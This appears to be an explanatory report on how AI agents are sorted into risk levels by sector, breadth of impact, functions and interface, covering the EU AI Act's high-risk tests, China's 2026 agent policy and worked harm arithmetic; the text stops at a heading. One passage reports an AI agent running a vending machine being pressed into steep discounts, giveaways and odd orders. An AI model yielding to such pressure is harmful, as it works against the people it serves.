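# Risk Classification of AI Agents by Sector, Societal Impact, Functions and User Interface

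## AI agents and what it means to rate their risk

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions in software or the physical world, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. Businesses use agents to write code, manage supply chains and make payments. Because the same software can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, regulators, companies and researchers sort agents into risk levels, such as low, medium or high. An agent's risk level determines which duties or controls apply.

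A chatbot only produces text, while an AI agent can also act. When an airline cancels a traveller's flight, a chatbot can explain the rebooking rules, but an agent with access to the traveller's email and credit card can find another flight, buy the seat and cancel the hotel. The traveller may notice a chatbot's mistake about the rules before doing anything, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake has already spent the money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) singles out this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

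Beyond that, definitions vary widely. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989:2022, quoted in Yang's (2024) talk on agent security, *AI智能体的安全挑战及应对建议*, covers any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts towards its goals, which arguably includes a thermostat. China's official policy on agents, as translated by the newsletter Sinocism, is narrower and requires autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The AI company Anthropic uses the word only for systems in which a language model directs its own process and its own use of tools. Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, cites Anthropic's definition among others but declines to choose one, arguing that agents change too fast for a fixed definition. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI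 is* also distinguishes a single AI agent from "agentic AI", which generally means several agents that divide up a task and work on it together for long periods.

The choice determines how many systems a company must rate. The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), or TrustX ARC, includes "knowledge assistants" that retrieve and summarise information among its seven types of agent. Some of these assistants are more like the chatbot than the travel agent.

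### Risk before and after safeguards

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. An agent that misspells a customer's name every day may pose less risk than one that sends a large payment to the wrong account once a year. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which presents the capability framework of Singapore's GovTech agency, recommends five-point scales for rating impact, from minimal to catastrophic, and likelihood, from very rare to very likely. Impact and likelihood both depend on the setting. A hallucination (a fluent but false statement) might be tolerable in marketing copy but unacceptable in a legal document.

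Agents tend to raise both the likelihood and the severity of harm. TrustX ARC takes this point from earlier work by Chan and colleagues, who found that both grow with the degree of agency people give a system. One reason is the length of an agent's task. An industry leader whom Mohanty interviewed described the danger as the probability of error times the number of steps, which is roughly right while the product is small. If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance of error per step, the chance of at least one error is about 18% in a 20-step task and 63% in a 100-step task, where simple multiplication would give 20% and 100%. Real steps are not independent, since an agent that builds on its own mistake will probably make more, while one that checks its work may catch the first.

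An agent can cause harm without malfunctioning or being attacked. Mohanty describes a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes both sets, perhaps permanently. Its permissions allow it to do so.

The risk described so far is what risk managers call inherent risk, the risk an agent poses without safeguards. They call the risk that remains once safeguards are in place residual risk. An agent that pays a company's invoices has high inherent risk because it could send the whole balance to a fraudster. If the company caps each payment at €500 and has an employee approve every new payee, the residual risk is much lower.

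A company needs to know an agent's inherent risk to decide how much protection it needs, and its residual risk to decide whether to run it at all. A manager who confuses the two might rate the invoice agent "low" because of the payment cap, then drop the cap because the agent is rated "low", removing the only reason for the rating. Residual risk is also harder to estimate because it depends on the safeguards working in practice, and an employee who approves two hundred payees a day may have stopped checking them.

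### What a rating applies to

A risk rating for an AI agent can apply to a model, a system, a use or a single action. The model is the trained network that produces text and decisions. The system is the model together with its tools, memory, permissions and interface. The European Commission also distinguishes between model and system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that an agent contains at least a general-purpose AI model and counts as an AI system because it will usually have some form of interface.

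A rating of the model can cover what it might do for any user, such as finding flaws in software. Only a rating of the system can account for permissions a customer later grants, such as access to a bank account, because permissions belong to the system. Neither rating establishes what the customer will use the system for, which is the main basis for the EU AI Act's high-risk category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of an agent that screens CVs or ranks job candidates, which is high-risk however its provider describes the technology. The same software would not be high-risk on that ground if it ranked suppliers of office chairs.

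*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) rates risk more finely, by individual action, using the example of a hypothetical agent that makes phone calls for its user. The assessor draws up a table with a row for each event that might trigger a call and a column for each indicator, such as privacy, confidentiality or auditability. The assessor then ticks the indicators that each event satisfies and gives each row a level from 0 to 3. At level 0, the agent may call on its own. Level 1 requires risk reduction, so the agent's past calls serve as a guide to safer options. At level 2, the user should choose a service with enough insurance, and at level 3, the agent does not make the call. The same agent's calls can therefore receive different levels, depending on what triggers them.

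Finer ratings catch more risks but take more work. A company can rate a use once, before launch, whereas ratings of actions have to be made while the agent runs, possibly thousands of times a day. But a "low" rating for an office assistant doesn't show how risky it is for the assistant to delete a shared folder. The choice between rating uses and rating actions also affects who can do the rating. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, knows the model best. The deployer, which uses the system in its own activity, knows the setting, and *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* points out that the implications for a small manufacturer differ greatly from those for a multinational in finance.

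### Switch, ladder and matrix

Once it is clear what the rating applies to, the next question is what form it should take. In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier attempts to classify AI systems and found three basic forms. They judged each by whether it fits its purpose, whether ordinary staff can apply it, and whether it will still work as technology changes.

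A switch is a yes-or-no test of whether a system falls under the rules. One example is a 2020 definition from the engineering body IEEE, which requires that a system have some autonomy and adapt to its context. A fixed expert system that only organises information for a human does not meet these conditions, so the rules don't cover it. The definitions of "agent" above can also serve as switches. Switches are easy to remember and explain, but autonomy and adaptation come in degrees, so any cut-off will catch some harmless systems or miss some dangerous ones.

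A risk scale sorts uses by their potential for harm and attaches stricter duties to each higher level. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed a five-level scale in 2019. Applications with negligible potential for harm, at the first level, need no special measures. Those with some potential for harm face requirements such as transparency duties, and the third level adds approval before launch. At the fourth level, supervisors get a live interface for constant oversight. Applications at the fifth level are completely or partially banned.

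A risk ladder is defined by harm rather than by any particular technique, so it stays usable as techniques change. Its weakness is that someone has to assess the harm first, usually without reliable probabilities and often with a stake in the result. Mökander and colleagues note that executives under pressure to cut costs may not want too many risks flagged, and that a project's own managers may prefer to handle a risk locally rather than escalate it and see the project stopped.

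The matrix rates several factors separately, such as the setting, the data, the model and the task. It preserves the most information but takes the most work, since four factors with four grades each make 256 combinations. The factors also affect one another. Health care is a critical sector, for example, but a hospital's time-tracking software may not be a critical system. A matrix that lists technical categories also goes out of date as the technology changes.

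A switch is a ladder with two rungs, and a ladder is a matrix with a single factor. Lawmakers and companies often combine the three forms. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, as Mökander and colleagues describe it, first used a switch to decide what counted as an AI system and then a ladder to decide how strictly to treat it. A framework for agents may instead begin with a matrix and end with a ladder. It then needs an aggregation rule, such as taking the highest rating or the average, to turn several ratings into one level.

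### Three scales that all have "levels"

The literature on agents uses numbered levels to measure at least three different things. Risk levels measure how dangerous an agent is. Autonomy levels measure how much an agent does without its user, which is only one factor in its risk. For example, an agent that organizes a music library entirely by itself is highly autonomous but not very dangerous. Other scales measure how strongly an agent is protected.

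A Chinese guide for assistant agents belongs to the last kind. Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency, released it on 10 June 2026 with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and other bodies. Cao and Xiang (2026), in *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*, report its five grades:

| Grade | Name in translation | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Basic | Meets the industry's minimum compliance requirements |
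| L2 | Advanced | Adds auditing and resists ordinary security risks |
| L3 | Autonomous | Protects the agent through its whole life cycle and resists medium and high-level risks |
| L4 | Collaborative | Secures work across several agents, devices and organisations |
| L5 | Self-governing | Provides defence in depth and traceable audits, and resists advanced persistent threats |

The descriptions of the top three grades are about safeguards, but their names can be misread as steps towards independence. An L5 assistant is the best-protected kind, whereas level 5 on the German scale is a reason to ban the system, and the top level of an autonomy scale means that the agent runs more or less alone.

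An expert who helped write the guide told Cao and Xiang that users should choose a product whose grade suits the risk level of their setting. A hospital, for example, would look for a higher grade than a shop would. Users need a separate rating of danger to follow this advice, because the L-number does not provide one. The guide does add rules for some sensitive fields, such as requiring human review of operations on funds in financial services and barring medical suggestions from replacing a licensed doctor. Assessors determine a product's grade by reviewing documents, checking configurations, and running penetration tests and tests of its business functions. Xinhuanet co-edited the guide and published the article about it, so the article's praise is weak evidence of the scheme's merit, though it describes the grades clearly enough.

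### Four factors

People often use four factors to rate the risk of an AI agent. The deployment sector is the field in which the agent works, such as health care, hiring or banking. Breadth of impact is the number of people, organisations or connected systems that the agent's failure could affect. The functions factor covers what the agent can do and has permission to do, from reading a file to making a payment, and whether anyone can undo the result. The user interface, in a broad sense, is how people direct and supervise the agent and which parts of the work they keep for themselves.

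Much of this classification work predates the current generation of agents. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) gave policymakers five dimensions for classifying a system: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. It uses the 21 sections of the United Nations' industrial classification for sector. Deployment can be a pilot project, narrow (one company or a small region), broad (one sector across several countries), or widespread (across countries and sectors). Users can be untrained amateurs, practitioners trained in the particular system, or AI experts. The framework also covers how autonomous the system's actions are and what role humans play.

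The OECD framework describes an AI system but does not assign it a risk level, though its authors hoped it would become the basis for a tool that did. It also leaves out safeguards, so it cannot show residual risk. Its criteria do not include permissions, so two customer-service systems could receive much the same description even if only one could issue refunds. The OECD's later post on agentic AI names autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact as possible grounds for new typologies. These are close to the four factors but do not yet form a scheme.

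Drawing on interviews with experts at eleven organisations, Mohanty identifies five features that make AI agents hard to govern: autonomy, tool use, action over many steps, influence on the environment, and adaptability. One researcher told Mohanty that influence on the environment is the main determinant of risk. Mohanty also sorts harms by who suffers them, using individual, organisational, national, societal and geopolitical categories, and argues that harm can spread from one category to the next.

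In a hypothetical example, a retail bank runs three connected agents: one verifies new customers, one approves credit and one transfers money. A foreign attacker exploits a flaw in the verification agent to open accounts under invented identities. The credit agent relies on that verification and approves loans, and the transfer agent sends the money across borders before any employee notices. If the agents were rated separately, the verification agent might seem the least worrying because it neither lends nor moves money.

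The case supports Mohanty's complaint that the EU AI Act classifies by use and sector, when assessment should also start from the features of the agents themselves. The scenario is plausible but hypothetical, so it cannot show how often such chains occur. The paper does not turn the agent features and levels of harm it describes into a classification. It suggests that a matrix of risk levels against agent features and the likelihood of cascading harm "could serve as a useful diagnostic tool", but it does not fill one in.

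## How the deployment sector affects the risk level

The deployment sector is usually the easiest of the four factors to establish. A company knows whether it is buying an agent for a hospital ward or a mail room before it tests the software. Both the EU and China base much of their classification on this kind of knowledge.

The argument for rating agents by sector depends on three premises: the harm an error causes depends on the setting, someone knows the setting in advance, and the uses within a sector are similar enough to share a risk level. If all three hold, a regulator can set one risk level for each sector and apply it to every agent deployed there.

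### Testing the argument

The harm an AI agent can cause depends on its setting. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they pressed for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These losses were trivial because the agent was only running a vending machine. If a hospital's purchasing agent were as easy to persuade, the hospital might run out of a drug.

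The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions as well as its sector. A hospital agent that can only read out the canteen menu is close to harmless, and is less dangerous than an office agent that can delete the company's files.

The claim that uses within a sector are similar is much weaker, and some of the best evidence against it comes from a regulator. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems belong in the EU AI Act's high-risk category, with many worked examples. Its examples from recruitment alone reach very different results:

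| Use in recruitment | Result under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk | Evaluates candidates and influences who advances |
| Aims job advertisements at people selected by age, education or profession | High-risk | Affects who learns about the vacancy |
| Writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications set by a recruiter | Exempt | Performs a narrow procedural task |
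| Writes job descriptions and works out the qualifications itself | High-risk | Influences who can succeed |
| Flags discriminatory wording in advertisements | Outside the category | Doesn't recruit or select anyone |
| Answers new employees' questions about company policy | Outside the category | Helps only after hiring is over |

Two tools that write job descriptions could be the same software, except that one has a candidate-ranking feature switched on. A single risk level for all of recruitment would either place unnecessary requirements on the tool that only checks wording or let the ranking tool avoid requirements it should meet. The EU therefore uses the sector to narrow down what to examine, then assigns risk levels to particular uses within that sector.

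A developer can predict the sector in which customers will use an exam-grading tool, but not an agent that can operate any website. For example, a customer might buy such an agent to book travel and later ask it to clear an inbox that contains job applications. If the agent separates the promising applicants from the rest, it has started doing recruitment work, although neither the developer nor the customer decided that it should.

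### The EU AI Act's high-risk test

Under the EU AI Act, a provider answers a series of yes-or-no questions to determine which of four risk levels applies to its system: unacceptable, high, limited or minimal. The first question is whether the software is an AI system. Under the Act, this roughly means that it works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs. Most agents meet this definition.

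The provider then checks the list of banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban, which began to apply in December 2026, covers "nudification" apps and other systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities are particularly relevant to agents, and that developers may need to design safeguards against both practices.

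Some bans depend on the setting. An employer may not use AI to read its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop that used similar software on its customers would not break that ban, but the software would normally count as high-risk.

A system that passes this check can still be high-risk by either of two routes. The product-safety route, in Article 6(1), covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and cars. The system must be such a product or a safety component of one. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the rules. This route doesn't cover most smart home appliances because they don't meet both conditions.

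A safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission illustrates this with two AI systems for household heating. One optimises combustion in a gas appliance to save energy. Although saving energy is not a safety function, the AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that an AI fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion. The other system adjusts the heating schedule to the household's habits. It is not a safety component because its failure would only leave residents cold or raise their bills.

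This example supports rating by consequences more than rating by sector, since both systems heat homes. It also shows the limits of the product-safety route for agents that work only in software. The draft does not count purely financial loss, damage to reputation or inconvenience as danger, so an agent that wires a company's savings to a fraudster has not endangered health or safety in this sense. The route does cover software supplied separately from a product, including updates, add-ons and remote services, so an agent that a manufacturer adds to a machine after sale could qualify. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Artificial intelligence*, considers the draft's reading of the conformity assessment test broad and expects it to cover substantially more systems.

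The other route, in Article 6(2), matters more for most agents. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

An agent that works in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes one of the specific uses listed there, and the European Commission expects most systems in the eight areas to fall outside the list. In essential services, for instance, the list includes evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals. A system that evaluates only companies' finances is not high-risk on this ground, even if its mistakes could bankrupt a company with hundreds of employees. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its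 legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf, so this use does not fall under the law enforcement area.

The list is closed, which gives providers some certainty. Regulators cannot add a use just because a new agent worries them, but the Commission can amend the list by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and must review it every year.

A system on the list remains high-risk even when a human supervises it. If an agent ranks job applicants and a recruiter approves each ranking, the agent is still high-risk, because the recruiter's approval doesn't change its purpose. The Act requires human oversight once a system is high-risk. In this respect the classification resembles a rating of inherent risk, and it avoids the mistake of the manager who rated the invoice agent "low" because of its safeguards and then removed them.

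But the AI Act would probably classify the same invoice agent as minimal-risk if its provider sold it only for paying suppliers, even if it had authority over the company's whole bank balance. Annex III does not list that use, and the agent is not a safety component. Data protection and financial law might still apply, but the Act would not require the provider to cap the agent's payments.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

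A system that performs a listed use can still avoid the high-risk level. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do only minor work around a decision and do not materially influence its outcome. A provider can claim the exemption if the system's purpose meets any one of four conditions:

| Condition | Example of a system that could qualify |
|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Converts visa documents into text and marks exact duplicates |
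| Improvement of work a person has already completed | Flags contradictions in a finished report |
| Detection of patterns in past decisions, with proper human review | Finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading |
| Preparation for an assessment | Finds the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim |

The exemption is narrow. The visa system loses it if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or suggests what the official should do next. A system that checks a person's completed plan and replaces it with a substantially different one does more than improve it. A system that recommends how to decide a particular benefits claim does more than preparatory work, even if an official makes the final decision.

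Many agents would struggle to stay within these limits because much of their usefulness comes from choosing the next step. A document agent that only files applications into fixed folders might qualify. If its developer also lets it follow up on missing evidence, decide which cases look urgent and draft a recommendation, each addition involves it more in the decision and makes the exemption harder to justify.

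A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting who will be a reliable employee is. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. It might qualify for the exemption because it detects patterns, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and remains high-risk. A customs system that assesses shipments from their routes and descriptions is not profiling, because it evaluates goods rather than people.

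The draft also tries to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk level by splitting a system into parts. If several components together materially influence a decision in a listed use, the Commission treats them as one system. This expressly includes agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions. A function can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision.

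In Mohanty's hypothetical bank, one agent verifies customers, one approves credit and one transfers money. The credit agent is high-risk if it evaluates individuals, and the verification agent would then probably be high-risk too, because the credit decision depends on its output. The transfer agent acts only after that decision, so a bank might argue that it is separable and therefore not high-risk, even though it moves the money.

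The draft is not entirely consistent on this point. One paragraph groups agents together only when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph can be read as denying the exemption to every component of an agentic system, and it refers back, apparently by mistake, to a passage about natural persons. The narrower reading fits better with the rest of the draft, which allows the exemption for separable functions.

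Providers decide themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must record their reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to escape the rules. Nobody carries out a separate assessment of how dangerous the system is. If a listed system meets one of the four conditions and does no profiling, the exemption applies even if some risk remains.

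### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems, which include managing risks, keeping logs, ensuring good data and providing for human oversight, do not apply yet. The Act originally applied them to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to the product-safety route from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU gave the amendment its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

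One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Providers that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that these bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A provider can therefore determine that its agent is high-risk before most of the standards for making it compliant are available.

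### General-purpose agents

Classification under Annex III depends on the intended purpose, which is hard to identify for an agent that can work in any sector. The Act defines it as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, promotional and sales materials, other statements and technical documentation. A provider of a general-purpose agent could try to avoid the high-risk level by not naming a sector.

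Under the draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a general-purpose agent would be high-risk by default unless its provider consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable without such limits, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

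Prohibiting a high-risk use in the terms of service does not by itself keep an agent out of the high-risk category. For example, a provider might advertise an office agent as able to handle any business task, with a video of it picking candidates for interview, while the terms of service prohibit using it for hiring. Under the draft, the video outweighs the prohibition, and the agent is high-risk. To avoid this classification, the provider would have to describe the agent's limits clearly and concretely and keep them consistent across all its materials. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, suggests that providers of broadly applicable systems revisit their sales materials as well as their terms.

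Providers can reasonably object that if foreseeable uses can become part of the intended purpose, this blurs the Act's distinction between intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside it. The Commission could answer that a use is not misuse when the provider invites it in its own description, and that foreseeability only helps to establish what a vague description covers. This answer is convincing for an agent described as able to handle any task, but less so when the provider describes a few office tasks and doesn't mention hiring.

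Elsewhere in the draft, capability alone does not determine the risk level. A tool for choosing between business tenders does not become high-risk just because it could, in theory, evaluate a self-employed bidder. The two passages suggest that a provider can rely on the purpose it states if that purpose is specific, but is responsible for every use if it lists them all. This rule is workable, but it does not settle cases between these two extremes.

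Even if the provider properly excludes high-risk uses, a deployer may ignore the exclusion. A small retailer might buy the office agent for its correspondence and then use it to rank job applicants. This changes the agent's intended purpose, so the retailer can take on a provider's legal duties under Article 25 of the Act. It would then be responsible for the documentation and risk management of a system it didn't build and probably cannot inspect.

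This arrangement gives providers a reason to write careful exclusions, but it does not necessarily make their agents safer. Two identical agents can have different risk levels because their providers describe them differently. The draft's paragraph on general-purpose systems calls for providers to describe their limits, but not to build agents that refuse excluded tasks. A technical restriction would be better evidence of a limited purpose, since a customer can overlook a contract clause more easily than an agent's refusal to rank applicants.

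The default can also be too strict. An agent marketed for every purpose is high-risk even for a customer who uses it only to organize a calendar. The provider must then either meet the high-risk requirements for the whole product or give up some of its market. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes from the draft guidelines' examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

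The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page presents the guidelines as a draft, with a public consultation open until 23 July 2026. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it had not appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, points out that authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it needs to document its reasons.

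### Whether the Act fits agents

*Regulating AI Agents* criticizes the Act more broadly for assuming that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that providers and deployers have distinct responsibilities. These assumptions work for a conventional system such as a credit-scoring tool, but the article argues that they become "brittle" when a system can act independently and adapt.

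The travel agent crosses a sector boundary when it starts sorting job applications. Its code is unchanged, but its area of use has shifted from one with no listed uses to one with several. Responsibility is also unclear, because one company may have trained the model, another built the agent, and the customer connected it to the inbox. According to the article, agents widen the existing gaps in what these parties know about one another's work. An assessment before launch can miss a risk that only arises when the customer combines the pieces.

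According to the article, most agents are AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's substantive duties for AI systems apply only at the high-risk level. Classifying more agents as high-risk would not solve everything, because the article finds that the duties themselves fit agents poorly. Accuracy, for example, is easier to define for a tool that predicts loan defaults than for an agent that runs a shop for a month. The vending-machine agent did some tasks well and failed unpredictably at others, and a single accuracy score would hide that pattern. The Act's oversight rules are also hard to apply, since people often buy agents so that they don't have to watch them.

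The European Commission's position is the best reply to the article, although it was not written as one. The Commission maintains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so no separate category is necessary. On this view, the high-risk list is only one of several protections. The bans apply in every sector, and an agent that interacts with people must meet transparency rules. The underlying model is also regulated. Its autonomy or ability to use tools can help justify designating it as a model with systemic risk, and its provider must then consider how agents might use it.

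The draft guidelines strengthen this reply because they treat linked agents as one system when the agents jointly influence a listed decision, and they classify general-purpose agents as high-risk by default. If the final version keeps these rules, the article's observation that agents are not necessarily high-risk will apply to fewer products.

The Commission is right that the Act covers agents, but coverage does not guarantee a suitable risk level. The invoice agent is an AI system under the Act, and the developer of a powerful model might have extra duties. Yet that developer doesn't know that a customer has connected the model to a bank account, and the rules for the agent do not treat the connection as a reason for a higher risk level. The draft helps with agents whose purpose is too broad but does little about agents with a narrow, unlisted purpose and extensive permissions. The Commission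 describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, and it could add some of the missing uses by amending Annex III, but the risk level would still depend on what an agent is for.

### Sector-based rules in China

China has a policy specifically for agents. On 8 May 2026, the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, joined its economic planning agency and its industry ministry in issuing the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The newsletter Geopolitechs published an English translation in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The Opinions both regulate agents and encourage their use in fields from scientific research to public services.

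Point 11 of the Opinions calls for "tiered governance" based on application scenarios and potential impacts. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators are to decide which uses to permit. They can require companies to file information about their agents, have the agents tested and recall them. In lower-risk fields such as daily entertainment and office work, governance relies on companies' own compliance assessments, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

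Under point 11 of the policy, officials decide in advance where agents may work in sensitive sectors, whereas under the EU's AI Act, a provider normally classifies its own system and an authority may check the result later. Deciding in advance could prevent providers from using their own interpretation to avoid the strict rules, but companies have to wait for the officials' decisions.

Point 11 does not list the sensitive sectors. Another part of the Opinions supports mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security, which may indicate which sectors count as sensitive but does not define them. Geopolitechs expects much stricter requirements for agents that control financial risk, assist with diagnosis, approve government applications or support the courts. It expects a general office agent to need mainly user authorisation, privacy protection and logs. These are informed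 predictions about how regulators will apply the policy, and the Opinions do not set out such requirements.

The Opinions' provisions on security and governance set no effective date and no fines. Their text does not support the claims in some secondary accounts that the Opinions are binding or have an enforcement date. Much of it consists of instructions to officials to study, explore or improve something, and under point 11 tiered governance should proceed "prudently". Filing, testing and recalls are to follow existing laws, regulations and standards, so a company's enforceable duties would come from those rules. The nearest thing to a new sanction is a voluntary credit evaluation system for businesses, with "lawful disciplinary actions" for abuses such as false advertising. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the state news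 agency's official notice, calls the document "guidelines" and gives no enforcement date.

Still, ministries and regulators will probably act on the Opinions, so a company planning a medical agent in China would be unwise to ignore them. The Opinions are closer to instructions for building a classification system than to a finished system.

Like any rating by sector, the Chinese approach has difficulty with sectors whose uses vary in risk. Office work includes formatting slides, but also ranking job applicants, paying suppliers and deleting customer records. If regulators put all of this in the lighter category, they will miss some of the most harmful things an agent can do in an office. They could avoid this by giving weight to "potential impacts", which point 11 mentions alongside application scenarios. But point 11 does not explain how to measure those impacts or what to do when the two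 criteria conflict. Elsewhere, the Opinions call for limits on which decisions an agent may make alone, though point 11 does not connect those limits to the tiers.

The EU and China could therefore treat a general-purpose office agent in opposite ways. Under the EU's draft guidelines, it is high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes the listed uses. Under China's policy, its use in office work suggests that self-assessment and platform rules would apply. Neither initial classification depends on whether the customer has given the agent access to a shared calendar or to the payroll.

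## How far an agent's effects reach in society

China's Opinions leave open how to measure an agent's "potential impacts". Part of the difficulty is that "societal impact" can mean four different things.

Severity is how badly a failure hurts one person. A wrong grocery order is a nuisance, while a wrong dose of insulin can kill. The OECD's deployment scale, which runs from pilot to widespread, roughly measures a separate factor, the number of people affected. Dependence is how much else stops working if the agent fails. Spread is the agent's potential to cause failures in other systems, as when a coding agent with a single user adds a flaw to a software library that thousands of programs rely on.

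An agent can score high on one of these and low on the others. Suppose a rural district uses an agent with a dozen users to dispatch its ambulances. On a quiet day, its failure might harm nobody. But if the dispatchers have no other way to find the nearest free ambulance, people could die during a one-hour outage. If a film recommendation agent with a million users failed for a whole day, its users could still choose films themselves.

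Breadth of impact covers how many people an agent affects, how much they depend on it and how far its effects spread. Severity is separate, but an assessor needs both to know how much harm a failure could do.

### Scale against severity

Suppose agent A reorders household goods for 10 million people. It makes a mistake in one out of every 10,000 tasks, and each mistake costs a customer €20. Agent B adjusts medication for 200 patients. It makes a mistake in one out of every 100 tasks, and each mistake seriously injures the patient. If each agent performs one task per person, A causes 1,000 losses totaling €20,000, and B causes two serious injuries.

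B should rank higher here. Ranking A higher would mean treating 500 losses of €20 as worse than one serious injury, and so valuing the injury at less than €10,000. The comparison looks even clearer for an individual, since a customer of A has a 0.01% chance of losing €20, while a patient of B has a 1% chance of serious injury.

This result depends on how often people use each agent. The expected harm is N × f × p × c, where N is the number of people, f the number of tasks per person, p the chance of error per task and c the harm each error causes. If A's customers use it every day and B adjusts each patient's dose once a year, A causes 365,000 losses a year and B still causes two injuries.

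If A's provider sends out a faulty update and every copy of A fails at once, A causes 10 million losses instead of 1,000, assuming one task per customer. A faulty update to B could injure at most its 200 patients. The last column of the table gives the value of one injury at which the two agents do equal harm. At any higher value, B ranks above A.

| Situation | A's €20 losses | B's serious injuries | Break-even value of one injury |
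|---|---|---|---|
| One task per person | 1,000 | 2 | €10,000 |
| A used daily for a year, B once | 365,000 | 2 | €3.65 million |
| Faulty update to A, one task per person | 10,000,000 | 2 | €100 million |
| Faulty updates to both, one task per person | 10,000,000 | 200 | €1 million |

Some people think no number of €20 losses adds up to a serious injury, so they would reject this arithmetic and rank B higher in every row. But even they should worry about the faulty update, because the losses may not stay small when they all happen on the same day. Ten million refund claims could overwhelm the retailer, and customers who rely on A for food or nappies might find that the shops have run out.

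This danger is hard to see in an average. If A's errors are independent, it causes about 1,000 losses on a normal day, and between roughly 940 and 1,060 on 95% of days. A 1% chance each year of an update that ruins every order for a day would add 100,000 expected losses to the usual 365,000 a year. That raises the yearly average by only about 27%, but on the day of such an update, A would cause 10,000 times as many losses as normal.

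It therefore makes sense to record two figures for an agent, one for ordinary errors and one for a simultaneous failure. B ranks higher on the first. Which agent ranks higher on the second depends on how one values an injury, but the two need different safeguards either way. A pharmacist can check each of B's doses. A's 10 million grocery orders are too many to check, but its provider can release each update to 1% of customers first, which would limit the damage to 100,000 losses if the provider notices the fault in time. This precaution lowers A's residual risk but doesn't change its inherent risk.

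### Scale in China's framework

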